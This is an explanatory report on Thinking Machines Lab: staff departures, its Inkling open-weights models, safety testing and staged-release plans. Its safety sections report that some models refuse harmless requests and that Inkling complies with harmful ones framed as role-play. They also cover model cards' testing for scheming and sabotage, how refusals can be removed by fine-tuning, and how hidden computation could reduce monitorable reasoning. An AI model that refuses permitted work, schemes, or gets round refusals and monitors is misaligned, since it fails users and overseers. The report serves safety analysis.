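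Tulloch's time at Meta was also short. On 9 September 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported his departure, citing one person briefed on it. Tulloch had apparently delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant, the day before. His reasons and plans were unclear. If the report is right, Tulloch stayed for about 11 months of a package reported to run for six years, and none of the first three co-founders to leave Thinking Machines Lab is still at the company that hired him away.

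### Why they left

Pay is the best-supported explanation. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the lab's employees told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages." The American Bazaar, again summarizing Business Insider, reported that some offers to founding members were worth well into nine figures, in cash and stock over several years.

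How soon staff could turn their shares into cash probably mattered as well. The lab could offer founding staff shares that might one day be worth a fortune, but Meta's stock trades publicly, and Kahn and Goldman noted that some researchers at Google and Meta can cash in theirs within months. OpenAI is still private but has bought back shares from employees. Two former employees told Fortune that many people made around $10 million that way, Forlini reported. Start-up staff also commonly receive no shares until they have worked for a year, which the earliest employees would have done by early 2026. If the lab followed that practice, they could by then leave and still keep some of their shares.

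But pay doesn't explain everything. Researchers were also leaving Meta for the lab, presumably not for higher salaries, although the lab's shares may have attracted them. Weng's letter is the only detailed explanation from a departing co-founder, and it is about her health.

The evidence for a disagreement over products is weaker. The same former researcher described "some frustrations about the lack of clarity on where the product direction was going" inside the lab, but said the lab had since resolved them. In January the lab's only product was Tinker. Kahn and Goldman saw a possible clue in the reporting lines, because the three men who returned to OpenAI would work under Simo, who ran products, rather than under the head of research, Mark Chen. Zoph's sales job is consistent with such a disagreement, but OpenAI may simply have needed someone to do it. Gross left after building a product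 that customers were already using, and Weng left just after the lab released its first model, so neither can have been tired of waiting for a launch.

Limited access to computing power is a plausible reason for the departures, but it is almost untested. Kahn and Goldman reasoned that older labs buy so many chips that Nvidia serves them first, and that newer labs may struggle to get enough for their research. They quoted nobody from Thinking Machines Lab who complained of this. The lab's deal with Nvidia won't provide new systems before 2027.

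The January exits reportedly made investors uneasy, but there is no public evidence that doubts about money caused the exits. The former researcher suggested that Simo had recruited prominent staff partly to hinder the lab's fundraising. This is one person's guess, and OpenAI had obvious reasons to want these researchers anyway. If that was the aim, the effect was limited, since the lab was back in talks with investors by September, even after Weng had also left.

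### The six co-founders in late 2026

| Co-founder | Left the lab | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Still there | Chief executive |
| John Schulman | Still there, by 虎嗅网's count in late July | Chief scientist |
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025, for Meta | Leaving Meta in September 2026, according to one unnamed source; next step unknown |
| Barret Zoph | 14 January 2026, for OpenAI | Left OpenAI in June 2026; next step unknown |
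| Luke Metz | January 2026, for OpenAI | At Meta since August 2026, according to one unnamed source |
| Lilian Weng | 28 July 2026, for OpenAI | Leads a team at OpenAI that supports internal research |

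## Openness and safety: the stated aims set against the releases

The lab kept releasing products while it was losing these people. Tinker opened in October 2025, a preview of "interaction models" for live conversation followed in May 2026, and four Inkling models came out between July and November. Much of the launch statement that Thinking Machines Lab had published in February 2025 is specific enough to check against them. (BGR quoted the safety commitments in an early report, and the wording on the lab's homepage is still the same.)

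| Commitment in the launch statement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frequently publish technical posts, papers and code | Met, though not for training code |
| Make AI that people can adapt to their own needs | Met |
| Build multimodal systems that work with people | Partly met: a preview, with no general release known |
| Build models at the frontier in fields like science and programming | Not met so far |
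| Prevent misuse of released models while leaving users as free as possible | Partly met: tests before release, little control afterwards |
| Share methods for building safe AI with the industry | Partly met: an outline without thresholds |
| Share code, datasets and model specifications to speed up outside alignment research | Partly met: code, weights and grants, but datasets and specifications not shown |

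The lab justified openness by saying that a few top labs held most of the knowledge of how to train frontier models, which limited public debate and people's ability to use AI well. It has since condensed its mission to building AI "that extends human will and judgment", which it links to a post called "The future worth building is human". This mission is too general to check as a commitment, since almost any developer could claim it.

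Murati gave her warning about structural checks, which Dina reported, in a Bloomberg interview in San Francisco on 4 June 2026. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) called it her first major media appearance since she left OpenAI. The warning is hard to square with her own reported power to outvote the rest of her board. Outsiders can provide some of the checks that such a board cannot, but only if the lab lets them see its models and safety evidence.

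### Tinker and the interaction models

A Tinker customer picks a model and writes a program that specifies the training examples, the loss function (the formula that scores how far the model's answers are from the wanted ones) and the training loop (the steps for feeding in examples and adjusting the model). The lab's computers hold the model and do the heavy calculation. The customer then tests the altered model's answers and trains it again if necessary.

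The lab demonstrated this by having Inkling fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e", which prompting alone couldn't reliably achieve. Inkling wrote the test and the training data, ran the job through Tinker and loaded the new weights. Although it was a stunt, the demonstration covered every step a customer would take.

Customers therefore control what the model learns, but the lab controls the machines, so it can monitor usage, keep its guardrails in place and cut off access. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a post on the lab's research blog, Connectionism, explains these controls and acknowledges that fine-tuning lets a user do more harm than querying alone.

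The interaction models address the commitment to systems that work with people. An ordinary chatbot waits for the user to finish before replying, and takes in nothing new while it responds. TechCrunch's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Unveils TML-Interaction-Small, a Full-Duplex Voice Model* explained that the lab's system cuts a conversation into slices of 200 milliseconds so it can listen, watch, think and speak at the same time. A fast model handles the conversation while a slower one works on harder tasks in the background.

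According to Particle.news' *Thinking Machines Introduces Interaction Models for Real-Time, Multimodal AI*, the lab reported a response time of about 0.4 seconds, or two slices, and large gains over OpenAI's GPT Realtime-2 on tests that depend on timing, such as counting actions as they happen. These results come from the lab's own benchmarks. The lab released the work as a research preview and planned limited trials later. The Inkling models include little of this work. The first two accept audio but reply only in text, and Inkling 2 Small doesn't accept audio.

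### Inkling and how open it is

Inkling came out on 15 July 2026. It is a "mixture of experts" model, so each token (a word or part of one) passes through only a few of its many specialized parts, called experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token to 6 of 256 experts, plus 2 that are always active. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reported 975 billion parameters in total, with 41 billion (about 4%) used for any one token. The lab trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

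The lab wrote in the same announcement that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed," and outside tests support this. Vals AI's *Inkling* ranked the model 41st of 42 on the company's main index. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed the smaller Inkling-Small in a similar tier to Inkling and gave it 40 points, against 51 for the Chinese open-weights model GLM-5.2. The lab presented Inkling as a good base for customization, a more modest aim than the frontier models described in its launch statement.

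Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the final phase of Inkling's training used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the competing Chinese lab Moonshot. Thinking Machines still trained Inkling's weights from scratch, and according to the researcher Sebastian Raschka, most of the computing in that final phase went to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. If anything, Kimi's role supports Thinking Machines' argument for open weights, because the lab benefited from another developer's open model.

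Anyone can download Inkling under the Apache 2.0 licence, which normally permits almost any use. A user of Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, objected in the discussion *Apache-2.0 license clarification* that the lab also attaches an acceptable use policy to the weights and requires people to pass it on. If so, Inkling is more restricted than its licence suggests, although the policy also gives the lab some legal means to act against misuse. Cost is a bigger obstacle, because the full version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and even the compressed one needs four.

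The lab released Inkling's weights but disclosed little about how it made them. Fortune (2026) noted that developers get neither the training data nor the source code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and the training-data documentation it links to even shorter, "with almost nothing of interest in it." The lab also published a *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), as European Union rules require. AIAL's *Inkling* (2026), an outside assessment of the lab's public summary, scores it 100 for completeness in one section but only 46 for clarity in another. Raschka found that every layer of the model has four small filters that mix information from neighbouring tokens, which is unusual, but the lab had published no experiment that isolated their effect. Readers can see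 how Inkling is built but not which choices mattered, which is the kind of knowledge the lab had said was too concentrated.

### What the safety tests cover

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) has results for two public safety benchmarks. On StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to get around its refusals, Inkling scored 98.6%. All nine models in the comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, so this benchmark does little to distinguish them. FORTRESS, which separates them better, combines dangerous requests that a model should refuse with similar but harmless requests that it should answer.

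| Model | Dangerous requests | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open weights) | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open weights) | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Inkling handled dangerous requests better than the five other open-weights models in its model card, and it refused few harmless ones. This is the best published evidence that the lab kept its promise to combine a high safety bar with freedom for users. But the lab ran the comparison itself, and it admitted that Inkling sometimes complies when a user makes a harmful request indirectly or through role-play. It advised developers to add a separate filter.

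The card gives conclusions but no figures for the gravest risks. The lab tested Inkling's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its hacking ability, and "loss of control", meaning deception or sabotage by the model. It concluded that Inkling was "materially below frontier capabilities" on loss of control and gave people no material help beyond what existing open-weights models offer. The card also has no results on how much ordinary customization weakens the model's refusals, which is surprising because the lab promotes Inkling as a base for customization. It also does not mention a test of whether Inkling could speed up AI research, which several larger labs check.

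Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats the larger model's safety section almost word for word, changing the name, even though the smaller model scored more than six points lower on the dangerous requests. The repetition may be harmless, but it makes the text look like a template.

The Connectionism post also describes a fine-tuning study that the lab based on earlier work by OpenAI. Testing a model with its refusals intact can make it look safer than it is, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals out. The lab therefore made versions with the refusals suppressed and measured what they could do. It judged from this study and its other tests that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what was already available. The design is sound, and the conclusion is plausible for a model this far behind the frontier.

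Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking risks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The lab hired or invited the testers and wrote the summary of their findings, so the summary is weaker evidence than the testers' own reports would be. Scale AI checked Inkling against the lab's "model spec", a document on how the model should behave. In 2025 the lab said it would share such specifications, but the model card doesn't mention this one.

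### The dispute over open weights

Thinking Machines Lab argues that open weights let many people shape AI and inspect the assumptions that developers build into it. It says that expertise would concentrate in a few companies without strong open models. Its best evidence is safety research in which academics used open weights to discover that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its internal activity, or on the first few words of its answer. They couldn't have found this by sending questions to a closed model.

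The same discoveries also show attackers how to remove the refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2026) accepts that open models widen access and enable research, but objects that developers can't recall them and that users can bypass the safeguards by fine-tuning. The lab concedes both points. Its answer is to compare each model with those already available, look for ways to remove dangerous knowledge before release, and widen access in stages.

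If every developer compares its release with models that are already public, each release can pass while the total risk keeps rising. Inkling is now part of the baseline for the next developer. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* made much the same complaint about an earlier release, calling the standard "a moving target" that developers apply without outside oversight.

Removing dangerous knowledge would answer the objection more directly, since a user can't unlock what a model never learned. Early experiments suggest that filtering the training data can do this and leave unrelated abilities intact. The lab presents the idea as an open research question and accepts that a capable model might work out the missing material itself. In August 2026 it offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits to work on this and related problems (*Announcing Safety Research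 Grants*). The grants support outside safety research, although the credits are for the lab's own product.

A released model cannot be recalled, and how much that matters depends on the harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* distinguishes dangers that society must prepare for in advance, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, from crimes like hacking, which society can respond to as they happen. Inkling is too weak to make the first kind a serious worry, but a much stronger successor might. Axios reported in July that the lab was already training more powerful models.

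### Staged access, and the two Inkling 2 models

The lab's plan of 31 July 2026 would widen access to a strong model roughly as follows:

- Selected defenders can query the model early, so that they can find and patch weaknesses before attackers have it.
- Vetted defenders can also fine-tune it, to build tools that detect and block attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers get access to its internals and study how it fails.
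- The public can use it while the lab monitors for misuse and can still withdraw access.
- Anyone can download the weights.

At each point in this sequence, the lab would choose "the most open option the evidence supports." It doesn't treat the order as fixed or promise that every model will reach the end. But it hasn't specified what evidence would stop a release. It listed that as an unanswered question and promised a fuller framework with access criteria and stop conditions. When it launched Inkling 2 Small in November, it still cited the July post as its approach, which suggests that the fuller framework hadn't appeared. The lab also doesn't appear to have published a frontier safety framework, the kind of document that commits a developer to act when a model crosses a set danger level.

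The plan also suits the lab commercially. Its middle stages depend on a service that lets people fine-tune a model without getting a copy of its weights, and the lab sells one, Tinker. This gives the lab a reason to keep a model on Tinker longer than safety requires, though it isn't an argument against the plan.

Inkling's weights had come out on launch day, two weeks before the plan, without going through the public stages. Thinking Machines Lab held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing, and its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) announced their release on 30 July.

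Inkling 2 Small was the first real trial of the plan. Despite its name, it has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Thinking Machines Lab made it available on Tinker on 5 November with closed weights, so customers could fine-tune it but couldn't download the results (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The lab intended to release the weights under Apache 2.0 the following week, once outside testers had finished. The public was therefore using and fine-tuning the model before those tests were complete, which is defensible only because the lab could still shut off access. Naming the week in advance also suggests that the lab expected the testers to find nothing serious.

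It is unconfirmed whether the weights came out. PyTorchKR's *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026) found none on Hugging Face on 7 November, but they weren't due yet. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), a page about the launch of the next model on 20 November, described Small as having come out "on the company's Tinker platform first" and Mini as the one that a team can download and run. That hints at a delay without establishing one. (PyTorchKR also found 17 test results in Small's model card that were missing from the table in the announcement, including two coding tests on which it trailed two Chinese rivals. The lab did disclose the weaker results, just less prominently.)

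The lab publicly released Inkling 2 Mini's weights on launch day under Apache 2.0, with no closed period first. That fits the plan if the lab judged such a small model to be low-risk. Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, 3.4 billion of them active, and runs on a single workstation. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) explained its main novelty: some layers run three times, so the model performs as if it had more parameters. The repetition could matter for safety, because a model that does more computation between words may write out less of its reasoning, leaving less for people to monitor. According to TrustList, the lab studied this and reported internal safety tests. TrustList mentions no outside tests.

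The software company Unsloth published a compressed copy, *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF*, on the day of the release. If someone finds a serious problem with Mini, the lab can take down its own files, but it can't withdraw Unsloth's copy or any that people have already downloaded.
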